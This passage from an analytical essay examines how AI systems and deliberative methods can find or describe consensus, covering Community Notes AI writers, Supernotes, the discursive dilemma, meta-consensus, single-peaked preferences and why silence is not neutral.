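Rescoring only helps diagnose the failure. Operators who publish a draft because it passes a threshold they lowered after seeing the votes are changing the meaning of consensus to get a result. The best scores can also help them decide what to do next. If the leading draft misses a 60% threshold by two points, more drafting is worthwhile. If every draft gets about 20% from one group, it makes sense to ask about that group's conditions sooner.

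A new generator should differ from the old one in more than size. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their small model, trained for the task, did better than a much larger general model that was prompted to do it. Human drafters are also worth trying, since participants preferred the human mediator's statement 44% of the time.

Testing many drafts makes it likely that a bad one will pass by chance. Suppose 1,000 drafts each have 50% true approval in two groups, and the system asks 20 people from each group about every draft. If a draft needs 70% approval from each sample to pass, about three will pass by chance. The operators should therefore put any draft that passes to a final vote with new participants.

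If no draft passes and the operators find no contradiction, they can conclude only that the search found no acceptable response. They should report how many drafts they tested, where the drafts came from and how many real votes each received, so that others can judge how thorough the search was.

### Whether more drafts help on Community Notes

AI note writers have greatly increased the number of candidates on Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that notes published per day rose 86% between September 2025, when the first AI writer joined, and September 2026, though other changes during the year may have contributed. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had no human-written draft. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from covering posts that no human had written about, which doesn't require resolving a disagreement.

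Second attempts are a better test, and they sometimes succeed, though less often than first attempts. In June, X's AI writer reconsidered 36,632 posts on which it had proposed a note that hadn't yet passed. Its filters allowed new notes on only 1,363 of them, partly because a revision had to be meaningfully different from the original. Of those 1,363, 78 (5.7%) got a published note, compared with 7.9% to 10.5% for first attempts.

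Changing the author can help too. Of the posts with a published note, 41% had no AI-written note that passed, but only 30% had no AI-written draft at all. So on about 11% of these posts, AI drafts failed and a human draft passed. The AI's failure on those posts did not mean that an acceptable note was impossible.

Whether AI writers seem to draft better notes than people depends on whether the comparison uses the same posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months, but AI and human writers often wrote about different posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts, and found that X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

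Timing may explain much of that gap. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

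The improvement was uneven, however. On the 0-to-1 rating scale, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes with left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning raters. Of the three groups, right-leaning raters also gave the human notes the lowest ratings, so better drafting hardly raised the lowest group's average.

R Street Institute also calculated the success rate among notes with a final verdict, which was 88.8% for AI writers and 68.5% for people. This rate excludes notes that got too few ratings as well as notes on which raters remained divided, so it can't show whether AI writers are better at overcoming disagreement.

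Feedback can also improve drafts. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes and found that they generally became more helpful as raters suggested changes. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim helped most. But X published these notes less often than ordinary human or AI notes, and a major reason seemed to be that they received too few ratings. The system treats each new version as a separate note, so additional drafts may leave each version with fewer ratings.

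Adding AI accounts doesn't necessarily add much variety. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, the bots' topics and languages reflect how their operators set them up. X's writer also learns from past ratings, which may steer it away from unusual drafts that could have passed. In the Los Angeles election case, none of the 60 drafts passed. More candidates help when nobody has written a good note, but there is much less evidence that they help when one side rejects the correction itself.

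### Statements that pass because they are vague

A search can also appear to succeed when the groups have not really agreed, as when both approve of "a fair share" but expect different amounts.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, the researchers measure ambiguity by asking people whether a policy permits particular cases. If *x* is the average answer for a case, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the disagreement about that case is

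4*x*(1 − *x*)

The disagreement score for a case is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if they are evenly split. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all cases. For example, suppose we ask two equally large groups whether "a fair share" permits a 60–40 division in favour of the first. If everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no, the score is 1. If the policy instead says "each group gets exactly half", everyone should say no, so the score is 0.

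The researchers used language models to invent cases and simulate people's answers, and by this measure found that ambiguous Polis statements don't tend to have higher bridging scores. The statements came from four conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria.

Among Habermas Machine statements from groups that had disagreed at the start, the more ambiguous ones got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity seemed to make supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

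This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out false consensus. The simulated answers correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.48 across 20 university speech policies), and the researchers didn't check them against people's answers for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements. An average relationship is also weak evidence about the one statement a search selects from hundreds. And if a system counts "slightly agree" as approval, a vague statement can lose its strong supporters' enthusiasm and still pass.

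Before reporting a consensus, a system should therefore ask people from each group to apply the statement to a few difficult cases. Asking a language model whether the text sounds vague may not be enough. When a language model directly rated the ambiguity of one set of 20 policies, its ranking was nearly the reverse of the intended order. The researchers had designed the set to expose this weakness, so the result shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common.

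Groups may also choose to leave a detail open, for example so that a rule can adapt to new technology. This is a real agreement if they know what they are postponing. If they discover they interpret the statement differently, the system can add the disputed case to the text and hold another vote.

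## Splitting a question into parts that can and cannot be agreed

A group can reject a response over one claim even if it agrees with the rest. Besides testing complete responses, a system can test each claim separately, in four steps.

1. List the claims that a full answer would have to assert or deny, and let members of every group add to the list.
2. Sort the claims into definitions, facts, predictions and values.
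3. Ask each group about each claim, and also about the whole question.
4. Publish the claims that reach the approval threshold in every group, and name those that don't.

Sorting the claims by type helps because each type needs different treatment. The system should settle definitions first, or people may vote on the same words with different meanings in mind. It should check facts against records before the vote, because all the groups may share a false belief. A trial can sometimes test a prediction. Evidence rarely settles a dispute about values, so the system may only be able to report the dispute.

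Suppose a council is considering closing its main shopping street to cars, and the approval threshold is 60%. The figures in this table are invented.

| Claim | Type | Residents | Shopkeepers | Accepted by both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed" still allows buses and morning deliveries | Definition | 88% | 82% | Yes |
| Crashes injured 41 people there in five years | Fact | 94% | 91% | Yes |
| Closure would reduce injuries | Prediction | 92% | 74% | Yes |
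| Closure would drive away customers | Prediction | 31% | 83% | No |
| Most of the traffic would move to side streets | Prediction | 52% | 55% | No |
| Preventing injuries justifies some loss of trade | Value | 81% | 44% | No |
| The council should compensate shops that lose trade | Value | 72% | 90% | Yes |
| The council should close the street | Whole question | 78% | 29% | No |

The system could report that both groups expect fewer injuries and support compensation, but disagree about whether shops would lose customers and whether the gain in safety would justify that loss. People also disagree about the claim about side streets, but the split is nearly the same in both groups. A six-month trial closure could test the predictions about shops and side streets.

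If the system published only the accepted claims, every sentence would be true and agreed, but readers would probably conclude that shopkeepers support the closure, when only 29% do. The disputed claims should therefore be as prominent as the agreed ones, especially when the decision depends on them.

### Accepting the reasons but not the conclusion

Even a complete list of agreed claims can support a conclusion that most people reject. In a simpler version of the example, commuters are a third group of the same size as the other two, and everyone within a group agrees. All three groups accept that the council should close the street if, and only if, closure would reduce injuries and shops would keep their customers.

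| Group | Fewer injuries? | Shops keep customers? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopkeepers | Yes | No | No |
| Commuters | No | Yes | No |
| Share accepting | Two thirds | Two thirds | One third |

Each group's views are consistent, but the majority positions, taken together, are not. The council closes the street if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but keeps it open if it votes on the closure directly.

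Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as a general problem for groups. It is now called the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each premise, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

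List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. Their theorem applies to any set of questions that includes two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that combined claim. It covers rules that accept every combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, and decide every claim in the same way, using only people's views on that claim. No such rule can always produce collective judgments that are consistent, answer every question, and include everything that follows from them.

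### How much agreement the premises need

The dilemma disappears if every person accepts every premise and the premises settle the conclusion, because each person then has to accept the conclusion too. Below unanimity, different people may reject different premises. If a share *p* of a group accepts each of *k* premises, the share that accepts all of them could be as low as

1 − *k*(1 − *p*)

With two premises at 60% approval, that is only 20%. To guarantee that a share *t* of the group accepts the conclusion, each premise needs approval of at least

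1 − (1 − *t*)/*k*

For a 60% threshold, this means 80% approval for each of two premises, 92% for each of five and 96% for each of ten. Every group has to approve each premise at these rates, so 60% approval in every group isn't enough.

The premises also have to include the claim that links the others to the conclusion. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) describes three experts judging whether there will be significant global warming. Two accept that emissions are above a critical level, and two accept that emissions above that level would cause significant warming. Only one accepts both, so a majority rejects the conclusion. A system that tested only the claim about emissions would miss the claim that they cause warming.

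A lower threshold is enough if the system's published claims only need to be consistent with each other. For *k* claims, including the conclusion, List and Pettit report that it is sufficient to require more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people to accept each one. Fewer than 1/*k* of the people then reject each published claim, so at least one person accepts all the published claims, which must therefore be consistent.

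For two premises and a conclusion, the system would publish only statements that more than two thirds of people accept. In the three-group example, it would publish nothing. But if 70% accepted each premise, it would publish both, even though as many as 60% might reject the conclusion. If 60% did reject it, the system wouldn't contradict itself, because that is too few for it to publish the denial, but readers would still draw a conclusion that most people reject. The only safe check is to ask people about the conclusion directly.

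### How the choice of parts can steer the result

Whoever lists the claims can influence the result. In the three-group example, a council could get the street closed by asking only about the two premises, or keep it open by asking only about the closure. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) studies which voting rules are immune to such influence. One of the two central requirements is that the result respects any consensus, even an implicit one. Giving up the employees' pay rise because each premise passed would violate this requirement, since all three employees oppose giving it up.

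It isn't always clear which claims are premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a shopkeeper who is certain that the street should stay open may infer that the injury forecasts are wrong, instead of using the forecasts to decide whether it should stay open.

Splitting claims more finely also makes each one easier to accept. If five claims each have 90% approval, and people's opinions on them are independent, only 59% of people accept all five. At a 60% threshold, the claims would pass separately but fail as a paragraph. The percentage of claims that groups agree on therefore means little, because someone could raise it by dividing one undisputed fact into ten.

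Groups may also misreport their beliefs if they know which conclusion a premise supports. If the council decides by voting on the premises, shopkeepers who believe closure would reduce injuries can keep the street open by denying it. Support for that premise then falls to one third. A direct vote on the closure removes this incentive but does not show the groups' reasons. A system can reduce the incentive by telling the groups that it will not treat agreement on the premises as agreement to the closure.

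### Finding the claim that matters

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their answer to the whole question. To find one, the system could ask shopkeepers whether they would support the closure if a trial showed that customers kept coming. If support rose from 29% to 65%, the prediction about customers would be a crux for many of them. If it rose only to 33%, the trial would do little to resolve the dispute.

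*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports that in fact-checking studies, corrections reliably change beliefs but have negligible effects on attitudes. The paper suggests that people's attitudes may depend on other beliefs than the ones corrected. If so, a system should ask people which claims matter most to them before it looks for agreement.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find or design tests of their competing claims. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other half were experts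 concerned about the risk.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes, mainly questions that events would answer by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall wasn't all due to the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the greater attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

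The best question for bringing the groups closer together was whether an evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

A question can be important to both sides even when its answer isn't expected to bring them closer. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both think some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimates will rise to 45% and 3%, and if it doesn't, they will fall to 20% and 0.5%. The gap will be either 42 or 19.5 points, and its average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 24 points, the same as the gap now.

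The expected gap can shrink only if the two people also disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the first person thinks it has an 80% chance, and would move to 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. The second thinks it has a 20% chance, and would move to 4% if it happened and 0.25% if it didn't. The gap would be 26 points if the event happened and about 5 if it didn't. If we use the average of their two probabilities, 50%, the expected gap is about 15 points. A system looking for cruxes should therefore ask people how likely they think each result is, as well as how it would change their views.

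The concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one group's questions would often not have persuaded the other.

Splitting the question revealed some agreement. Both groups' median forecast was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the concerned group a 40% chance. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A summary that mentioned only the agreed forecasts would also leave out a more than hundredfold difference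 in their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because the groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of it to broader differences in worldview, such as how quickly the groups think the world usually changes and how far they trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These differences are hard to turn into questions that can be settled by 2030. The study was small, and the concerned participants came through referrals from the project's funder and the effective altruism community, so the results may not apply to other experts.

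### Adversarial collaboration in science

Adversarial collaborations between scientists usually concern narrow questions that an experiment can address. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. None of them thought the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own.

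Many of the 29 survey respondents came away with a better understanding of the problem. One scholar said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. This is a useful result of splitting a question, since two theories that seem to conflict may each be right under different conditions. Twenty-seven respondents were willing to do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of those had reservations. But every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably overstates how well these projects go.

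Language models can help separate the claims. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to organize two research camps' competing claims and suggest experiments. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. The researchers refined the designs, ran two experiments, and found that people do. The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses then converged. The study didn't compare this collaboration with an unaided one, so it doesn't show that the language models caused the convergence.

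The results probably differ in large part because an experiment could test the disputed claim about faces directly, while the forecasters mainly disagreed about events decades away. Philip Tetlock is an author of all three studies, so results from other teams would be valuable.

### Supernotes

The parts people can agree on may also be scattered across several failed responses. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes* that X showed no note on 91% of the posts that had a proposed note. They suspected that many useful notes failed because each was one-sided or gave only part of the context. For example, one post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note pointed out that he lacked the authority, and another that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. A Supernote combines such points in a single note.

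For each post, a language model writes 100 candidate notes from different combinations of the proposed notes. The system removes candidates that contain opinions, biased language or new links. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random sample of raters would judge the rest, and the Community Notes formula converts these predictions into scores. The system selects the candidate with the highest score.

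The researchers tested Supernotes on 100 posts with 42 Americans, split equally between left and right. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time, and rated Supernotes 0.76 for helpfulness on average, compared with 0.58 for the best existing notes. In a smaller test, they preferred the chosen Supernote to a random candidate 61.5% of the time, so the selection step helped too.

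But the Supernotes averaged only 0.32 under the Community Notes formula, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes and the 0.40 needed for publication. The researchers had included only posts for which their model predicted a Supernote would score above 0.40, so the predictions were too high on average. However, each note received only about five ratings, and they might have scored higher with more.

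Merging notes is most promising when they fail because they are incomplete or badly worded. If one side rejects the correction itself, a merged note can keep it and probably fail, or leave it out and possibly mislead readers. Selecting candidate notes by predicted approval favours those that leave it out. To prevent this, the system could require every candidate to address the post's main claim.

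### Agreeing on a conclusion for different reasons

Groups can also accept the same conclusion without agreeing on the reasons. List gives the example of a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members value its beauty, others its religious significance or the tourism income it brings, and a majority rejects each proposed reason for protecting it.

The reverse of the discursive dilemma can also occur. If three equally large groups each accept a different reason, and any one reason is enough to support the conclusion, everyone accepts the conclusion but only a third accept each reason. A system that tested only the reasons would report an impasse even though everyone agrees on the conclusion. This is another reason to ask about the whole question as well as its parts.

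The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on the deeper reasons for it. Sunstein's account concerns judges, but List applies the idea to collective decisions in general. Supporters of this approach argue that agreement on the reasons is often unnecessary, and that seeking it can destroy the agreement people already have. For example, an atheist who supported an environmental policy might object if the legislature declared that its purpose was to protect God's creation.

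Critics argue that a legitimate decision needs public reasons. Without them, a majority could act on a passing impulse, and nobody could check whether its decisions were consistent. List associates these concerns with Philip Pettit's work on collective reasoning and Ronald Dworkin's on integrity in law.

An agreement without shared reasons may also give little guidance when circumstances change. If a company proposes a small hotel in the habitat, members who value tourism may welcome it and those who value the wildlife may object, and the original agreement doesn't settle the dispute. But such an agreement may be more durable if one reason fails. If tourists stopped coming, the members who cared about beauty or religion would still support protection.

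Agreeing only on the conclusion works better for a single decision than for a general policy. It is also less useful for fact-checking, because a reader who sees only that a claim is false cannot judge the evidence. For a policy question, a chatbot could state the shared conclusion and attribute each reason to the people who hold it. Nobody would have to endorse the others' reasons, and readers could see which new cases might divide the groups.

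## Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Groups that accept neither the same conclusion nor the same reasons may still agree on what divides them. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) calls this meta-consensus and distinguishes three kinds. Normative meta-consensus means that each side recognizes the other's values as legitimate, even if it ranks them differently. Epistemic meta-consensus means that each side thinks the other's factual beliefs are relevant and reasonable to hold. Preference meta-consensus means that the sides agree on the nature of the choice, including which options are worth considering.

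Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia, on which they found three camps.

| Camp | Most important value | Belief about the road | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | It helps the community | Keep it open |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment | Keep it open |

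Two of the camps put the environment first but disagreed about the road's effect on it, so a summary that set environmentalists against locals would be wrong. The Optimists, for example, thought tourism could make more people care about the rainforest. No camp was hostile to the others' values.

A citizens' jury of twelve people then discussed the road. At the start, no more than four jurors ranked any one of five policies first. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. The jurors still disagreed, but they now saw the real choice as closing the road or keeping it open in any form, because any open road would bring more development.

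### Single-peaked preferences

*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes agreeing on an answer from agreeing on how a problem is structured. People agree on the structure if they think about the options along the same dimension, such as how much access a road provides. Their preferences are then likely to be single-peaked, meaning the options can be put in a single order where each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the farther they are from it in either direction.

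The five policies for the track, from most access to least, were to seal it, upgrade it with gravel, stabilize its steep slopes, leave it alone or close it. Suppose five people rank them like this:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Seal, upgrade, stabilize, leave, close |
| 2 | Upgrade, seal, stabilize, leave, close |
| 3 | Stabilize, upgrade, leave, seal, close |
| 4 and 5 | Close, leave, stabilize, upgrade, seal |

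These preferences are single-peaked. Someone who ranked sealing first and closing second would break the pattern.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, the median person's favourite wins or ties every majority vote against another option. Person 3 is the median here, so stabilizing the road wins. Persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to anything that gives less access, and persons 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to anything that gives more. Single-peaked preferences rule out the majority cycles that can occur when people disagree along several axes.

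But the median winner may be unacceptable to some people. Persons 4 and 5 would rather leave the road alone than stabilize, upgrade or seal it, and the other three would rather leave it alone than close it. If leaving the road alone is the default, every possible change is worse than the default for somebody, even though all five people see the choice the same way. Agreement on the structure of a problem can help a vote produce a stable result, but it doesn't guarantee a response that is acceptable to everyone.

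### Whether discussion brings preferences into line

List suggests that discussion could make preferences single-peaked in three steps. People would settle on a dimension, agree where each option lies on it, and then each rank the options by distance from their own favourite.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers it again. Participants ranked options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

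The researchers measured how close preferences were to single-peaked by finding the order of the options that fits the most people's rankings:

*S* = (people whose rankings fit that order) / (all people)

*S* is 1 if everyone's ranking fits the same order, but its minimum isn't 0. With three options and no ties, a ranking fits an order unless it puts the middle option last. At least one option is the last choice of no more than a third of the people, so an order with that option in the middle fits at least two thirds of them. The minimum falls to one third with four options and 2/15 with five, so changes in *S* are more informative than its level.

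| Public attention to the issue | Number of issues | Average *S* before | Average *S* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

*S* rose by an average of 0.10 across the 13 issues. It rose most, from 0.52 to 0.80, on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

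Agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so people did not generally move towards the same answer. Learning seems to explain part of the change in *S*. On the ten issues with a usable knowledge test, *S* rose by an average of 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end and 0.05 among those who knew less. If people had only copied the rankings of politicians they liked, knowledge should have mattered less.

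An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the rise. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came in the period when that half discussed it.

However, nine of the 13 sets of rankings were about electricity in Texas, and *S* did not clearly rise on any of the three prominent issues. List and colleagues expected this, because the public had already discussed those issues. But an *S* of 0.75 with three options is only a quarter of the way from the minimum to a perfect fit, so *S* could still have risen a lot. Consensus-seeking systems mostly deal with prominent disputes, where this evidence is least encouraging.

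Later simulations suggest that discussion can even make matters worse. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that when simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, reproduced their results and built another model, in which people also revise their beliefs about where candidates stand. Preferences became more single-peaked in that model, but it assumes that people move towards an average of one another's opinions, and real participants' starting opinions predicted their final ones better than the model did. Neither study shows how often real discussions help.

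Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, studied real forums with a different measure. For each pair of participants, they calculated how similar the two people's views were on a list of statements about the issue, and how similarly they ranked the policies. Their index is high when the two similarities match, so that people with similar views favour similar policies and people with different views favour different ones. The index rose in 16 of 19 forums. For the Bloomfield jury, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a study in Uppsala, it rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey.

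This is fairly good evidence that discussion helps people connect their policy choices to their reasons. But two of the researchers had helped develop the theory. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) argues that deliberation ought to produce meta-consensus. The index also doesn't test whether participants can say what they disagree about.

### How a system could describe a dispute

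A system could look for this kind of agreement by drafting a short statement of each side's position and a sentence on where they disagree. It would then ask people on each side whether the statement of their own position is fair, and ask everyone whether the description of the disagreement is accurate. It would revise whatever people rejected and publish only what every side recognized as accurate.

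In the example of the council deciding whether to close its shopping street to cars, the sides should be supporters and opponents of closure, not residents and shopkeepers. The 29% of shopkeepers who support closure wouldn't recognize the opponents' case as their own. Many opponents would object to a draft that said they put trade before safety, because most of the shopkeepers who did not support closure still expected it to reduce injuries. A better draft would say that opponents expect fewer injuries but also fewer customers, and don't think the gain justifies the loss.

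This search is easier than the search for an agreed answer. When groups judge a whole answer, a sentence added to satisfy one group may make the answer unacceptable to another. Here each side judges its own statement, so improving one statement doesn't make the other less acceptable. Only the sentence about the division has to satisfy both sides.

A side may prefer a flattering statement of its position to an accurate one. The system could limit each statement's length, attribute its claims to the people who hold them, and forbid accusations about the other side's motives. If a side rejects every draft, the system could invite its members to write their own.

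The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check in 2011, the ideological Turing test. Someone passes if they can argue for a view they reject so convincingly that its supporters can't tell them from one of their own. To apply it here, the system could show supporters of closure two statements, one written by a real supporter and one by the system, and ask which is genuine. Guessing would be right half the time, so if 100 supporters answered, about 40 to 60 correct answers would be consistent with a pass. But a statement full of familiar slogans might pass too, so the system should also ask them whether the statement gives their real reasons.

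People can sometimes describe opposing views well, as both groups did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Language models may be able to do this too. Stray and colleagues had a model write answers with a paragraph for each side, and the two sides approved of these answers almost equally. But people were rating complete answers, so their approval doesn't show that the sides agreed on what divided them.

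### When the description is part of the dispute

Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss a dialogue on HIV-AIDS policy in Colorado, whose 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted the group to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral one. A system that described the dispute as a disagreement over how best to protect public health would already have taken the activists' side.

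After monthly and then weekly meetings, both sides accepted a sentence saying that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They also agreed on specific measures, including moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Neither side had changed its values. When someone later asked whether being gay was a choice, the mediator sent everyone home.

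The case suggests that a description can say the two sides disagree about the framing itself, with one seeing a moral issue and the other a health issue. But getting even this far took a mediator and many meetings, so a written description alone might not have been enough.

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that agreeing on how to see a problem can be harder than agreeing on an answer. List expected choosing the dimension to be the hardest step, because placing the options on it is often a factual matter. They reply that many political disputes are about those facts and about what the words mean. For example, feminists of different schools and conservatives may all support "gender equality" but disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it. Ottonelli and Porello also object that putting everyone on one dimension turns people who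 merely differ into opponents.

These objections are strong against forcing a dispute onto a single axis but weaker against a written description, which can list several points of division and any differences in how the sides use a word.

Even a framing that both sides accept may come from a campaign. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president together attacked the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that people therefore saw the choice mainly as elitist versus non-elitist. After a Deliberative Poll, participants saw it mainly as a choice between a republic and a monarchy. A system that had asked each side to approve a description before the poll might have published the campaign's framing. Systems should therefore also test descriptions on people who have heard the arguments.

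Accepting a description doesn't imply respect for the view described. In the dispute over the Los Angeles vote count, both sides might accept the sentence "some people believe the count was rigged", while one side still thinks no reasonable person could believe the count was rigged. The sides would then agree on what they disagree about without epistemic meta-consensus. A system should ask separately whether each side considers the other's values legitimate and its beliefs credible, and shouldn't imply mutual respect if either side says no.

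A description can also make a settled question look open. If every sentence needs both sides' approval, the side that is wrong can block the correction. The Los Angeles description would then present the fraud claim and the official record as two equal positions. To prevent this, the system could let each side approve the statement of its own view but not the findings of fact.

Someone must then decide which findings to include. Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude claims backed only by science that partisans funded or carried out. On climate change, this rules out the skepticism financed by fossil fuel companies and the work of the Worldwatch Institute, which they call consistently alarmist. Partisan funding is a reason for suspicion, but a partisan's study may still be right, so it would be better to judge the evidence directly.

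### Whether consensus machines overvalue agreement

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a similar case in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM). He worries that optimizing the wording of statements may create an illusion of consensus, and points out that the system's developers didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other. In his view, the friction that the machine avoids helps people understand the values behind a disagreement.

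Groups can approve a vague statement that they interpret differently, so their agreement may be an illusion. But people can approve a joint statement without giving up their positions, as the Habermas Machine groups that remained divided show. Sætra also accepts that technology might be able to optimize the search for consensus, even if it can't optimize deliberation as a whole. People could use a system for that search and still meet with each other. Friction also isn't always helpful at the start, which is why the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders began with separate dialogues.

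Deliberative theory also offers clarifying disagreements as an alternative goal. Niemeyer and colleagues cite the argument that this is just as valuable as seeking consensus. A system with this goal would address the complaint about overvaluing agreement, but not the complaint that its users never meet.

To test how much meeting matters, researchers could randomly assign opponents to read a description of their disagreement that both sides had approved, to meet with a mediator, or to do both. They could then test how well participants predict the other side's answers and whether they consider its values legitimate. If reading worked nearly as well as meeting, a system could help many people who will never attend a forum. If meeting worked much better, the description might be more useful as preparation for a meeting.

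## Why saying nothing is not neutral

When a system can't find an answer, or even a description of the dispute, that every group accepts, it can say nothing. Silence can still favour some groups over others, because it leaves the default outcome in place and the groups may value that outcome very differently.

Suppose a town's rent cap is about to expire, and the council will act only on a recommendation that both tenants and landlords approve. The table gives invented values for each outcome on a scale from 0 to 10.

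| Outcome | Tenants | Landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Cap expires | 0 | 10 |
| Cap continues for one year | 6 | 6 |
| Cap becomes permanent | 10 | 0 |

If the system recommends nothing, the cap expires and the landlords get their best outcome. Tenants would accept either alternative, but landlords would reject both. Now suppose the law made the cap permanent unless the council acted. The groups would want the same things, and still no response would be acceptable to both, but recommending nothing would now give the tenants their best outcome. In both cases the town does not get the one-year extension, which is worth 6 to each group.

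### Neutral intent, effect and justification

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) include refusal among eight ways for AI to approximate neutrality, but also argue that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. They distinguish neutral intent from neutral consequences. Philosophers also discuss a third kind of neutrality, neutrality of justification.

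A choice is neutral in intent if the people making it aren't trying to help one side. Silence can be neutral in this sense, for example if designers adopt one rule for every topic before they know which side it will help. Outsiders can't observe intentions, but they can check whether a system applies its rule evenly.

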